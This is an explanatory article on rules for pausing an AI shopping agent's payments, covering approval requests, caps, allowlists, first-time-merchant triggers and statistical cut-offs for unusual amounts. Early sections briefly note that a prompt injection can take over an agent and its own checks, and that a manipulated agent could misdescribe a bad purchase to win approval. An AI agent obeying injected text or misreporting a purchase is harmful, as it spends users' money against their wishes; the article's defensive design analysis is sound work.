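# Novelty and anomaly triggers for pausing an AI agent's purchase

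## How a purchase pause works

An AI purchasing agent is a program, built on a language model, that searches shops, fills a cart and pays on a person's behalf. It can make a *bad purchase*, which is one the user would have refused if they had seen it accurately described. This can happen because the agent misreads the instruction, the merchant is a fraud, or the agent encounters a *prompt injection*, which is text placed where an agent will read it and written to make it act against its user's instructions.

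One safeguard is to stop the payment before it goes through and send the user an *approval request*, a message asking them to approve or refuse it. Pausing every purchase would defeat much of the purpose of having an agent, so designers need a rule for choosing which ones to pause. The simplest rule is a *fixed threshold*, which requires approval for every purchase above a set amount, whatever the user's history. The alternative is to compare the purchase with a *baseline*, the record of what the user has bought before. A *novelty trigger* pauses a purchase when something about it is new for the user, such as the merchant or the category. An *anomaly trigger* pauses a purchase when a measured quantity, usually the amount, is far from its normal range.

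### From the instruction to the refund

Suppose a customer tells ChatGPT to find wireless headphones for under $150 and buy them. The example comes from Ortutay and Sweet's interview with Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, in *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop* (2026). The agent searches, picks a pair and puts it in a cart. At checkout, it either requests a means of payment from a wallet, the software that holds the user's cards, or enters a card number it already has. The merchant then sends an authorisation request through the card network to the issuer, the bank behind the card. If the issuer approves, it sets the money aside. The merchant later claims the money, a step called capture, and the charge usually settles within one or two days of authorisation, according to *Issuing for agents*, Stripe's guide for developers who give cards to agents.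 If the headphones were a mistake, the customer can still ask the merchant for a refund or dispute the charge.

The settled amount can differ from the authorised amount, such as when a restaurant adds a tip, or a supplier ships half an order and charges for all of it. In Stripe's worked example, a $75 authorisation settles at $92. A pause before payment cannot catch the extra $17, so someone has to compare the two amounts afterwards and file a dispute. On Stripe, a dispute expires unless it is submitted within 110 days of the charge clearing.

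A trigger can sit at several points along this path, the earliest being the agent. The agent has the user's instruction, so it is well placed to notice that the cart holds two pairs of headphones instead of one. But a prompt injection that takes over the agent also takes over this check. *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (Cross, 2026) describes the usual remedy, in which developers put the spending rules in separate code that runs outside the model's reasoning and before any payment command.

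The wallet is a more natural place to ask a person, because the merchant has not yet requested any money. In *Giving agents the ability to pay*, Hill describes how agents use Link, Stripe's consumer wallet. The agent files a spend request with some context on the purchase, and the user gets a notification and can approve the request on the web or a phone. Link releases a one-time card or a payment token only after the user approves, and it can restrict either one to a single merchant, a single currency and a maximum amount. Some payment schemes also have the user sign a mandate, a tamper-evident record of what they agreed to. However, the agent supplies the context for the spend request, so a manipulated agent could describe a bad purchase as a good one.

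There is almost no time to pause a purchase at authorisation. A business that runs its own agent cards on Stripe has two seconds, by default, to answer each request before the card's standing rules apply, which is too short for a user to read a notification and think it over. In practice, a trigger at this point has to decline the payment, ask the user, and let the agent try again. Stripe similarly advises declining anything that looks suspicious and referring it to the agent or a human reviewer.

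The card side also has less information. The request gives the merchant's name and location, the amount, and the *merchant category code*, a four-digit number that card networks use to classify a merchant's line of business. It doesn't list the items unless the developer attached order details to the card beforehand. Without those details, a $140 pair of headphones and a $140 gift card from the same electronics shop look alike. Issuers partly compensate with fraud scores, which combine many weak signals into one number.

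The merchant has the opposite problem, since it sees the whole cart but knows the customer only from earlier visits to its own shop. Its fraud system may also flag the agent as fraudulent. OpenAI has warned that risk systems can flag legitimate agent purchases, causing them to be declined or cancelled (Constantin, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, 2026). The industry calls it a *false decline* when a bank or merchant refuses a legitimate card payment on suspicion of fraud. Some merchants block agents without judging each purchase. Amazon stops outside agents from buying on its site, and United Airlines said in November that it would block them from booking tickets.

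### Allow, ask, refuse or delay

Wherever the check sits, it can allow the purchase, ask the user, refuse outright, or delay the purchase for a set time so that the user can cancel it. Asking and delaying both hold up the payment and notify someone, but if the user doesn't respond, a purchase awaiting approval doesn't go through, while a delayed one does. Under Stripe's approval rules for business accounts, for example, an approval request lapses after 14 days (Stripe, *Set up two-party approvals*).

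The rules that lead to these outcomes are easy to confuse, partly because the same dollar figure can be used in more than one of them. A *cap* is the most the agent may spend, per purchase or per month, and a purchase that would exceed it fails. A $50 cap blocks a $60 purchase, while a $50 fixed threshold sends the user an approval request for it. A *merchant allowlist* blocks purchases from any merchant not on the list. All of these rules work from the first day because someone writes them down in advance. Novelty and anomaly triggers need a baseline first, and they adjust to the person. A $300 order may be routine for one household and unheard of for another.

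SpendShield, a small open-source package that checks an agent's payments against a policy file, fits most of these rules into a few lines. Its sample policy caps spending at $50 a purchase, $100 a day and $1,000 a month, and lists amazon.com and walmart.com as allowed merchants. It requires human approval above a fixed threshold of $30 and whenever the "new_merchant" setting applies, which is a simple novelty trigger. SpendShield can return ALLOW, APPROVAL or DENY, but it has no option to delay a purchase.

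The sample also shows how one rule can make another nearly redundant. If the allowlist refuses every merchant except Amazon and Walmart, the new-merchant setting can fire at most twice, once for each. A novelty trigger is useful only where the user lets the agent shop around.

SpendShield's developer wrote it after an accident in August 2026, when an automated test placed four real orders of ¥99 each. The test was supposed to fetch a price preview, but the developer had put the "dry run" flag where the server ignored it. A $30 threshold would not have stopped any of the orders.

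### An invented shopper, and three ways to score a trigger

We can put numbers on these rules using invented figures for a shopper who made 240 purchases last year at 60 merchants, 24 of which the shopper used only once. The median purchase was $32. Amounts are roughly lognormal with a log standard deviation of 1, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, so small purchases are common and a few are very large. About two thirds fall between $12 and $87. The mean is about $53, and the year's total is roughly $12,700.

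Suppose an agent does this shopping and also attempts four bad purchases over the year. A trigger pauses 12 of the 240 wanted purchases and three of the four bad ones. Each of the 12 is a *false alarm*, a pause on a purchase the user wanted.

| Measure | Definition | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | Share of wanted purchases that the trigger pauses | 12 of 240, or 5% |
| Catch rate | Share of bad purchases that the trigger pauses | 3 of 4, or 75% |
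| Precision | Share of paused purchases that are bad | 3 of 15, or 20% |

Precision is the figure users notice, because it is the share of approval requests that turn out to matter. Designers have the least control over it, because it depends on how common bad purchases are. If bad purchases were ten times rarer, the same trigger, with the same false-alarm and catch rates, would stop three of them in ten years and raise 120 false alarms, so precision would drop to about 2%.

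### What products offered in late 2026

Most consumer products avoided choosing a trigger by asking the user to approve every purchase. When Hill announced Link's wallet for agents, every spend request needed the user's review. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), published on November 13, presents a security check on every purchase as a selling point. The user reviews the items, total and card, then confirms with a fingerprint or face scan. Apetrei's *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* (2026) reported on December 4 that the wallet was opening to a cheaper subscription tier and still required this confirmation. Claude Duet, the background agent that Anthropic released as a preview in October, also buys online only with the user's approval, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026).

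The companies don't expect this to last. Stripe plans to let Link users set spending limits and choose when an agent may act without approval. OpenAI expects people to hand purchases over to agents entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Forestell told Ortutay and Sweet that people would approve most purchases at first. After a thousand such approvals, he suggested, the agent might ask, "Do you want me to just not check?" The agent would then go from asking every time to never asking. Novelty and anomaly triggers are one way to have it ask about only some purchases.

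The products that already let agents buy unsupervised rely on fixed limits. *Agent cards*, from the financial technology company Mercury, describes virtual cards for businesses, each with a daily, weekly or monthly spending cap. Only a person can raise the cap or unfreeze the card. Mercury describes no approval request for individual purchases, so a scam that fits under the cap goes through, and the cap only limits the loss.

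When Visa (2026) announced its partnership with OpenAI in June, it listed spending limits, approval thresholds and restrictions by merchant category as controls for users to set. Visa also told Ortutay and Sweet that users would have a set of approved merchants, which amounts to an allowlist.

In *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026), Walmart put the control on the merchant's side by introducing Agent Profiles, which register each AI assistant separately within a customer's account. The Straits Times reported that the profiles were due within a month of the October 21 announcement. Customers would either approve every purchase or let the agent buy alone up to a limit such as $50, $100 or $200. If that limit applies to each purchase and the invented shopper made all 240 of the year's purchases through such a profile, about 79 would exceed $50, about 30 would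 exceed $100, and 8 would exceed $200. A first-time-merchant trigger would be useless here because there is only one merchant.

Stripe's approval rules are the most flexible of these controls. They apply when a business lets an agent operate its Stripe account through a specially tagged key. By default, the agent needs a person's approval to send a payment or transfer, pay out funds, convert currency, issue a refund or cancel a subscription. The business can narrow a rule by amount, by who is acting, or by how many requests arrive in a given time. It can also block the action instead of asking for approval. Stripe lists no condition for a new payee or for an amount that is unusual for that account.

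As of early December 2026, Stripe, OpenAI, Visa, Mercury and Walmart describe no ready-made control that pauses an agent's purchase because the merchant is new or the amount is unusual. (This doesn't cover Google, Amazon, Meta, PayPal or Mastercard.) Stripe comes closest. In its guide to agent cards, it suggests that developers scan past transactions for "unfamiliar businesses" and for amounts well above the cardholder's historical average, then freeze the card or flag the charge for review. But the developer has to build this check, and it runs after the purchase. Stripe also advises declining a purchase at authorisation when a high fraud score coincides with an unfamiliar country. The unfamiliar country is a kind of novelty signal, but the developer must add this check too.

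Banks can overrule the user's choices. JPMorgan Chase said in October that it was blocking outside agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them, as Hong reported in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (2026). In November it also blocked purchases by agents using card numbers that customers had given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. Purchases made with Stripe's one-time virtual cards also went through, although merchants complained that these count as commercial cards and cost more to accept. JPMorgan's block depends on who is buying and how they got the card details, so it stops a routine grocery order as well as a scam.

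*Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a June 2026 client alert from the law firm Goodwin, contains the clearest call for novelty and anomaly triggers. It advises companies that provide agent payments to pause and confirm when the merchant is unusual, the amount is atypical or the payment method is new. The advice rests on legal reasoning, and Goodwin offers no data on how often such pauses would occur or what they would catch.

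The reasoning concerns who bears the loss. Under the US rules for electronic transfers from consumer accounts, a payment counts as authorised if the customer gave the agent their credentials, even when the agent went beyond what the customer intended. Credit card law gives customers more recourse, because they can dispute goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, and in practice the merchant then bears the cost. Neither set of rules settles a dispute between the user and the company that supplied the agent, which is the case Goodwin worries about most.

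These triggers would probably miss Goodwin's own example of such a quarrel. In it, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every condition the user gave, but the passenger has to clear customs and recheck bags during a one-hour layover. If the user has flown with the airline before and the fare is ordinary, neither the merchant nor the amount would trigger a pause.

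## First-time merchants and unfamiliar categories

A program that pauses purchases from new merchants has to compare each merchant with the ones in the baseline, and merchants are hard to tell apart. If the comparison is too strict, the program pauses orders from shops the user has relied on for years, and if it is too loose, the program treats unknown sellers as familiar.

### Recognising a merchant

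The most widely available clue to a merchant's identity is the card descriptor, the short text next to the amount on a card statement. Baker, Baugh and Sammon (2021), in *Customer Churn and Intangible Capital*, used descriptors to identify where about two million Americans had spent their money. Removing capitalization, digits, punctuation and common words such as "inc" reduced about 25 million different descriptors to 1.5 million. Walmart and its subsidiary Sam's Club accounted for about 15,000 descriptors, and the median retailer had 41. A trigger that required an exact match could therefore pause a regular Walmart customer's order just because a different branch handled it.

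Looser matching causes the opposite error. The word "subway" matched sandwich shops, underground railways and small businesses with the word in their names, so Baker and colleagues counted only restaurants with an average payment under $20. Automated matching by similar spelling produced too many false matches, so they did most of the work by hand. The 558 companies they identified covered about 32% of spending. A few wrong matches are more serious in a purchase trigger than in economic research, because a fake store can pick a name that contains a familiar one.

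Many small shops take cards through a payment facilitator. Visa's *Beyond the Acquirer* (2024) describes this as a "master merchant" that can sign up sellers on behalf of an acquirer (the bank that handles a merchant's card payments), or receive the acquirer's payouts on behalf of the sellers. The descriptor then needs two names, and Visa's *Standards reminders for merchant name descriptor field* requires an asterisk between the intermediary and the underlying seller. A trigger that reads only the text before the asterisk would treat every seller behind one facilitator as the same merchant, so after one purchase it would not recognize any of the others as new. A program also has to separate the two names before applying the clean-up that Baker and colleagues used, which would delete the asterisk with the other punctuation. Baker and colleagues could not identify the merchant when people paid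 through PayPal or Venmo.

New sellers are even harder to detect on marketplaces. Suppose the user has bought from a marketplace for years and the agent picks a seller there that opened last week. Visa requires a registered marketplace to send its own eight-digit identifier with every transaction, according to a summary of Visa's rules by Peach Payments, a payment company. That identifies the marketplace, which the user already knows. To detect the new seller, the trigger needs the seller's name or account number from the product page or cart. The agent and the marketplace have that information, but the card issuer usually doesn't.

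A numerical merchant identifier avoids the spelling problem, but only if each merchant has its own. In *Assessing the Gains from E-Commerce*, Dolfen, Einav and colleagues (2023) analysed US Visa payments from 2007 to 2017. For much of that period, Visa gave each large chain an identifier but grouped many smaller merchants in the same industry under a shared one, so a first order from an unknown shop could look like a repeat order from any other small shop in that industry. Visa's later data separate individual merchants and stores, but an acquirer may still issue a shop a new number when the shop changes banks, which makes a familiar shop look new.

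An agent that shops through a browser can also identify a merchant by its web domain. SpendShield requires an exact domain match in its merchant lists, so a lookalike such as walmart-deals.com doesn't count as walmart.com. But exact matching also treats amazon.co.uk and amazon.com as different merchants, and it can't distinguish between sellers on Amazon, who all share its domain. A trigger would be safer if it combined the domain with the seller's account and used the descriptor as a cross-check.

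### Whose first time, and how long it lasts

The user, the agent and the wallet's other customers can each have a different history with the same shop. The user's own history is the natural baseline for catching purchases the user never wanted, but it may be spread over several cards. *Customers and Retail Growth* (Einav, Klenow and colleagues, 2021) matched about half of the Visa credit cards in its 2016–2019 data to households. These households had 1.7 Visa cards on average, but 91% used only one at a given merchant in a given year. A single card's history is therefore a reasonable guide to the shops where the household uses that card. However, agents often pay with single-use cards, which have no history, so the wallet has to tie the baseline to the user's account rather than the card number.

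If the baseline starts with the agent's first purchase, every merchant is new on the first day, including the supermarket the user has visited weekly for ten years. Importing old card statements helps, but in-store purchases may say little about where an agent will shop online. Dolfen and colleagues found that 88% of online sales were at merchants where the same card had no in-store sales. (This doesn't mean that 88% of online sales were first visits. Someone who orders from a web-only shop every week would count towards the 88% too.)

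Using all of the wallet's customers as the baseline would produce far fewer approval requests, because at least one of them has usually bought from the shop before. This baseline would flag a new fraudulent store, but only until the first few victims had paid it.

A merchant's familiarity should probably expire, since shops close, change owners and let their domains lapse. *Development of New Methods for Detection and Control of Credit Card Fraud* (2025) tracks payment amounts with "exponential forgetting", which gives older transactions less and less weight. The same idea works for merchants. Suppose each purchase loses half its weight every six months, and a merchant counts as new again when its total weight drops below 0.2. A shop then stays familiar for about 14 months after a single purchase, and for almost three years after ten purchases in the same week.

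Treating merchants as familiar for a shorter time leads to more pauses. If familiarity lasted six months regardless of the number of purchases, a shop the user visits only for Christmas presents would be new every December. Delaying familiarity after a first purchase may also help. If a bad purchase immediately makes a merchant familiar, that merchant can charge the user again without a pause. Waiting until the user has received the goods, or until the refund period has passed, reduces that risk but leads to more pauses on second orders from honest shops.

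### How often a new merchant turns up

A wallet can estimate the false-alarm rate from the user's own history with a method I. J. Good published in 1953, building on work with Alan Turing. The method, called *Good–Turing estimation*, divides the number of merchants the user has bought from exactly once by the total number of purchases. The result estimates the chance that the next purchase will be at a new merchant. The invented shopper made 240 purchases and used 24 merchants exactly once, so the estimate is 24/240, or one purchase in ten.

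To see why this works, suppose we write each of the 240 purchases on a slip of paper and shuffle the slips. The last slip counts as a first visit only if its merchant appears on no other slip. That is true of 24 slips, so the chance is 10%. If the order of purchases carries no information, the chance that the next real purchase is a first visit should be nearly the same.

Let pᵢ be the chance that a purchase is at merchant i, and n the number of purchases so far. The expected share of purchases at merchants used once is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which equals the chance that a purchase is at a new merchant after n − 1 earlier ones. The trigger requires the chance after n earlier ones, Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, which is slightly smaller. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) cites a proof that the average difference is at most 1/n, or about 0.4 percentage points here.

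Chance causes more error than that bias. Rajaraman and colleagues derived a worst-case mean squared error of about 0.618/n for large samples, which means a typical error of about 5 percentage points for 240 purchases. The error is smaller for most shoppers. If the invented shopper used ten merchants exactly twice, the researchers' formula gives an error of about 2.7 points, so the true rate could easily be 7% or 13%.

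The false-alarm rate also falls as more shops become familiar. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) describes a related method, the Good–Toulmin estimate, for predicting how many new items will appear over a longer period. When that period contains as many purchases as the history, the estimate is the number of merchants used an odd number of times minus the number used an even number of times. If the shopper used 38 of the 60 merchants an odd number of times and 22 an even number, we should expect about 16 new merchants in the next 240 purchases. The rate would start near 10% and average just under 7% over the year, provided that familiarity doesn't expire. The method becomes unstable for periods longer than the history.

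The Good–Turing estimate assumes that a shopper chooses each merchant independently of earlier purchases and from a fixed mix. *Just Wing It* (2024) shows that the estimate can be badly wrong when each observation depends on the one before, and that more data doesn't necessarily fix it. Suppose someone has a 30% chance of switching to a new shop at each purchase and otherwise returns to the last one. The estimate is the share of purchases made at shops used exactly once. A shop is used exactly once only if the person switches to it and then switches away at the next purchase, which happens 30% × 30% = 9% of the time. The estimate would therefore be 9% when the true rate of purchases at new shops is 30%. Moving house or having a baby also breaks the assumption, as does an agent that starts comparing prices across shops the user has never heard of.

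### What people's purchases show

The best available figures come from Krumme, Llorente and colleagues (2013), in *The predictability of consumer visitation patterns*. They sampled tens of thousands of accounts from a North American and a European bank and kept only people who made 50 to 120 purchases a month at 10 to 50 different stores. The median North American customer used 64 merchants in six months, with the middle half of customers between 46 and 87. The European median was 101 merchants in eleven months, with the middle half between 69 and 131.

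Krumme and colleagues didn't report how many purchases were first visits, but each merchant in the record accounts for exactly one. Dividing the median number of merchants by the possible number of purchases gives a first-visit rate of roughly 9% to 21% for the North American customers and 8% to 18% for the Europeans. These figures overstate how often a trigger with an established baseline would fire, because they count the first recorded trip to a customer's regular supermarket as a first visit. The same division for the invented shopper gives 60/240, or 25%, against a Good–Turing estimate of 10%. A rate of 10% or below is therefore plausible for an established user. However, the customers in Krumme's sample bought far more often than the invented shopper, and many of their purchases were probably coffees and petrol that no agent would buy.

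Some evidence supports the assumption that shopping habits are stable. In *Patterns of Individual Shopping Behavior*, Krumme, Cebrian and Pentland (2010) studied 10,000 accounts over three months and found that the variety in people's shopping was largely stable over four years. Variety here means how widely people spread their purchases, so someone could replace half of their shops and keep the same variety. People whose accounts received more than $80,000 a year used a greater variety of stores than those whose accounts received less than $16,000, so the same trigger would probably interrupt richer users more often.

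The rate also depends on what the agent buys. Baker and colleagues found that grocers and utilities kept much the same customers from year to year, while hotels, car rental firms and clothing shops had high customer turnover. About 10% of companies got about 90% of their revenue from customers who had not bought from them the previous year. An agent that books holidays will therefore buy from new merchants far more often than one that reorders groceries. Online grocery shopping can still involve many first orders, at least while the market is growing. According to Mercatus, 23% of online grocery customers in the four weeks to September 28, 2021 were placing their first order with the grocer they used, and they accounted for 13% of sales.

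Research on other activities suggests that the rate keeps falling but never reaches zero. In *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013) studied words in texts, songs people played, edits to Wikipedia pages and tags on websites. In all four, the number of distinct items grew in proportion to N^β, where N is the total number of items and β is below 1, so the rate of new items fell in proportion to N^(β−1). *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) gives β as 0.45 for a collection of books and 0.78 for web tags. If shopping followed these curves, a user's rate would fall from 10% today to between about 3% and 6% once the history was ten times as long. For the invented shopper, that means ten years of purchases, so waiting for a longer history does little to solve the problem.

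Tria and colleagues also found that related items cluster in time, as when one new song leads to others by the same artist. *Universalities in the Avalanche Dynamics of Novelties and Non-Novelties* (2025) found that in several such systems, runs of new items were very short, while runs with no new items varied in length by orders of magnitude. If new merchants follow the same pattern, a user might go weeks without an approval request and then get several in one week while furnishing a flat, which would be more annoying than the yearly average suggests.

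### Unfamiliar categories

A category trigger pauses a purchase when the user has not bought from that kind of business before. For card payments, it relies on the merchant category code. *City consumption profile*, a study of more than 130 million Italian card transactions, explains that the first two digits give a broad group and the last two a narrower class. For instance, code 7311 is advertising services, which belongs to group 73, business services. A trigger based on the first two digits fires less often than one based on all four, but misses more.

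There are far fewer categories than merchants, so the new-category trigger fires less often. If the invented shopper used six category codes only once each, the Good–Turing estimate for new categories is 6/240, or 2.5%, a quarter of the rate for new merchants.

If each merchant has a single category code that never changes, the first purchase in a category is always also the first purchase at a merchant. Adding a category trigger to a new-merchant trigger would then catch nothing extra. The category trigger is useful mainly as a replacement for the new-merchant trigger, or as a filter that limits pauses to new merchants whose category is also new.

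The main weakness of merchant category codes is that they describe the shop, not the goods. A supermarket's code is 5411 whether the cart holds milk, a television or $500 in gift cards. If the user buys groceries every week, none of these looks unfamiliar. *Synthesizing Credit Card Transactions* (2019) lists Apple's code as 5045, which would cover both a cable and a $3,000 laptop. The authorisation request normally doesn't list the items either, so a trigger meant to catch the gift cards has to read the cart and classify each product. It would also fire more often, since a weekly shop regularly contains something new.

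The user's instruction can sometimes replace a baseline. Stripe suggests checking that the business name or category matches the agent's task, and gives the example of a travel-booking agent's card that works only at airlines and hotels. This check works from the first purchase and doesn't flag a flight requested by a user who has never flown. But an airline's merchant category code doesn't show whether the agent booked the right flight.

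### Asking about fewer new merchants

A wallet could cut false alarms by pausing for the user's approval only when the merchant is new to the user and is also either recently established or unrated. Most first purchases are presumably from established shops, and those would go through. The wallet could estimate a shop's age from the date its domain was registered or the date any of the wallet's customers first paid it. Companies apply similar caution to new vendors before paying them.

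A simpler version exempts large chains. In the data that Dolfen and colleagues used, merchants large enough to have their own identifier accounted for 69% of transactions. If first visits followed the same pattern, exempting these merchants would cut the invented shopper's rate from 10% to about 3%. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because people already know the big chains, so merchants that are new to them are more likely to be small.

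A wallet could also measure how unusual a new merchant is. *Modeling User Redemption Behavior in Complex Incentive Digital Environment* (2025) applies a technique from language processing to the order in which people visit stores. Stores that appear in similar sequences get similar numerical profiles, and a customer is considered to be exploring when the profiles of the day's stores differ from the customer's recent average. A wallet could use such a score to allow a purchase from a new bookshop if the user has already bought from another one, but pause the user's first purchase from a jeweller. The study uses the score to explain how customers spend loyalty points, so its value for catching bad purchases is unknown.

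The table compares these rules for the invented shopper, based on two assumptions. The first is that amounts at new merchants follow the same pattern as at other merchants, so half exceed the $32 median. The second is that 3 of the 24 merchants used once were young or unrated.

| Pause when the merchant is | Estimated false-alarm rate | Example of a bad purchase that goes through |
|---|---|---|
| New to the user | 10% | The wrong headphones from a familiar shop |
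| New to the user, and the amount is above $32 | 5% | A $20 subscription from an unknown website |
| New to the user and not a large chain | 3% or more | A mistaken order from a chain the user has never tried |
| In a new category | 2.5% | An order from a fake electronics shop, if the user has bought electronics before |
| New to the user, and young or unrated | about 1% | A mistaken order from any established shop |

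The age-and-rating rule pauses purchases least often, but it mainly protects against dishonest merchants. It does little when an agent misunderstands the instruction, because the agent can buy the wrong item from an established shop. Sellers can buy reviews and old domains, so the rule also needs evidence that is harder to fake, such as a long record of undisputed payments from other customers. It puts honest new shops at a disadvantage, because their first customers would all have to approve the purchase.

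## Amounts far from the user's spending history

The textbook way to detect an unusual amount is to pause any purchase more than three standard deviations above the baseline mean. (The standard deviation measures how widely amounts spread around the mean.) If amounts followed a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, this cut-off would pause only about 1 in 740 wanted purchases. But spending isn't symmetrical, because amounts can't fall below zero, while a sofa or a flight can cost fifty times as much as a typical order. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* when such large values are much more common than in a bell curve. A cut-off designed for a bell curve then pauses many purchases that the user wanted.

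### What people spend

Foster, Greene and Stavins (2025), in *2024 Survey and Diary of Consumer Payment Choice*, found that Americans spent an average of $70 per credit card purchase and $52 per debit card purchase. O'Brien and Phelps (2026), in *2026 Findings from the Diary of Consumer Payment Choice*, found that 17 of the average consumer's 30 in-person payments a month were under $25. That count includes cash and excludes online orders, so it isn't directly comparable to the card averages, but the figures suggest that a few large purchases raise the mean. The invented shopper's purchases average $53, and 40% of them are under $25.

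Foster and Hitczenko (2026) reported in *2025 Survey and Diary of Consumer Payment Choice* that the average payment in 2025, including bills, was $141. In the 2024 survey, bills were 20% of payments but 60% of their total value, which works out to a little over $400 per bill. A wallet that includes rent and insurance in the baseline will therefore rate a $400 shopping order as less unusual than it should.

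The invented shopper's lognormal amounts are a reasonable approximation of real payments. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) found that the logarithms of amounts in a public set of European card payments were roughly normal. The set covers 284,807 payments from two days in September 2013, according to *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance* (2025). The dataset repository OpenML lists a mean of 88, a standard deviation of 250 and a maximum of 25,691, so the largest payment is about 100 standard deviations above the mean. The set mixes many cardholders, so one person's amounts should vary less.

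In *The topology of card transaction money flows*, Zanin, Papo and colleagues (2016) studied about 15 million card operations a month at the Spanish bank BBVA. The amounts had a long tail that no single simple curve fitted, with a jump at €600, the default limit on debit card cash withdrawals, so a purchase baseline should exclude cash withdrawals.

There is little evidence on how an individual's purchase amounts are distributed. *Calculating optimal limits for transacting credit card customers* (2015) fitted a gamma distribution, which has a thinner tail than a lognormal, to one cardholder's purchases of about $37 each. *Tide* (2026) used lognormal amounts with a log standard deviation of at least 0.6 for software that generates artificial transactions. The invented shopper's value of 1 is within that range, but the value probably varies a lot between real users.

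### Four rules on the invented shopper

We can work out how often different rules would pause the invented shopper's purchases, whose amounts have a median of $32 and a log standard deviation of 1. We assume that the wallet has accurate estimates of these values and that the shopper's habits don't change.

A cut-off at the **mean plus three standard deviations** is about $260. The mean of a lognormal distribution with median m and log standard deviation s is m·e^(s²/2), which gives $52.76. The standard deviation is the mean times √(e^(s²) − 1), or $69.16, so the cut-off is 52.76 + 3 × 69.16. On the log scale, ln(260/32) is 2.10, and 1.8% of a bell curve lies more than 2.10 standard deviations above its centre. About 4 of the 240 purchases a year would therefore exceed the cut-off, compared with 0.3 under a normal distribution.

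The result doesn't depend much on the lognormal assumption. Under an exponential distribution, the mean equals the standard deviation, so the cut-off is four times the mean. The chance of exceeding it is e⁻⁴, which is also 1.8%.

A more serious problem is that large purchases raise the cut-off. If the shopper buys a $3,000 laptop, the cut-off jumps from $260 to about $670, and one bad purchase of that size would have the same effect.

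**Median plus three scaled median absolute deviations.** Statisticians often handle this problem with robust statistics, which a few extreme values barely change. The *median absolute deviation* is the median distance between the purchase amounts and their median. For this shopper, whose median purchase is $32, it is about $19.16. Multiplying it by 1.4826, which makes it equal the standard deviation when data are normal, gives $28.41. The cut-off is 32 + 3 × 28.41, or about $117. Since ln(117/32) is 1.30, the rule pauses 9.7% of wanted purchases, about 23 a year.

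The rule of **three standard deviations on the logarithm** takes the log of every amount before measuring the centre and spread. The cut-off is three standard deviations above the log of the median, which in dollars is 32 × e³, or about $643. Because the logs follow a bell curve here, the rule pauses the expected 0.13% of purchases, or 0.3 a year.

The simplest rule pauses a purchase only if it costs more than every earlier one. If every ordering of the amounts is equally likely, the purchase that follows n earlier ones has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the largest so far. After 240 purchases, that chance is 1/241, or 0.4%. Over the next 240 purchases, the expected number of pauses is 1/241 + 1/242 + … + 1/480, or about 0.7. These results hold for any distribution of amounts, provided there are no ties.

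The robust rule does worst because its threshold doesn't reflect the size of the shopper's most expensive purchases. The median absolute deviation describes the middle half of the purchases, roughly $13 to $51, and multiplying it by 1.4826 gives the right spread for the rest only if they follow a bell curve. The expensive purchases extend much further than that. Robust methods keep a few errors from distorting an estimate, but most of the extreme values in this history are genuine purchases.

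Robust statistics work well after a log transformation. The median absolute deviation of the logs is 0.6745, which scales to 1, so the cut-off is again $643. The laptop would hardly change this cut-off, but it would raise the one based on the ordinary standard deviation of the logs to about $740.

The standard boxplot rule has the same problem with skewed data. It flags any value more than 1.5 times the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) above the 75th percentile. *Visualization of Skewed Data* (2014) warns that this can wrongly label values as outliers when data are skewed. For the invented shopper, the cut-off would be $133.

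An adjusted version, which *RobPy* (2024) attributes to Hubert and Vandervieren, multiplies the 1.5 by e^(3MC) when the longer tail is on the expensive side. MC is the medcouple, a robust measure of skewness that equals zero for symmetric data. The shopper's medcouple is about 0.4, which raises the cut-off to about $290. *Finding Outliers in Surface Data and Video* (2016) also accounts for skew, by measuring spread separately on each side of the median.

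| Rule | Cut-off | False-alarm rate | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median plus three scaled median absolute deviations | $117 | 9.7% | 23 |
| Standard boxplot | $133 | 7.8% | 19 |
| Mean plus three standard deviations | $260 | 1.8% | 4 |
| Adjusted boxplot | about $290 | 1.3% | 3 |
| Largest ever | previous record, typically about $500 | 0.4%, falling to 0.2% | 0.7 |
| Three standard deviations on the logarithm | $643 | 0.13% | 0.3 |

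The lower cut-offs catch more mistakes. If the agent bought two pairs of $140 headphones instead of one, the $280 total would trigger the first three rules in the table but not the others. However, the first two rules would also pause the correct order for one pair.

### When the standard deviation never settles

A lognormal curve may underestimate how often the largest purchases occur. In *Power Law of Customers' Expenditures in Convenience Stores*, Mizuno (2008) analysed 9,750 receipts from a Japanese chain. The cheapest 90% followed a lognormal distribution, but receipts above ¥900 followed a *power law*, in which the chance of spending at least x is proportional to x^(−α). Mizuno estimated α at 2.5, so receipts of at least 2x were about 5.7 times rarer than receipts of at least x.

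An earlier study of about 100 million receipts from another chain found an even heavier tail. *Pareto law of the expenditure of a person in convenience stores* (Mizuno, Toriyama and colleagues, 2007) estimated an exponent of 2. The average customer spent around ¥400, but one bought 1,127 drinks and 2,254 sandwiches for ¥559,590. That purchase would be practically impossible on the lognormal curve that Mizuno fitted to receipts from the chain in the later study, because it would be more than nine standard deviations above the mean log amount.

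An exponent of 2 is the largest at which the standard deviation is infinite. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. A purchase ten times as large adds about a hundred times as much to that average, but under this power law such purchases are a hundred times rarer. Each tenfold range of amounts therefore adds about the same quantity, and the total grows without limit as larger amounts are included. A wallet can still calculate a standard deviation from any finite history, but the result tends to keep growing as the history gets longer, and it jumps when a purchase is larger than all earlier ones.

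With an exponent of 2.5, the standard deviation is finite, but estimates of it converge very slowly. Halving the typical error in the squared standard deviation takes about 32 times as many purchases, instead of the usual four.

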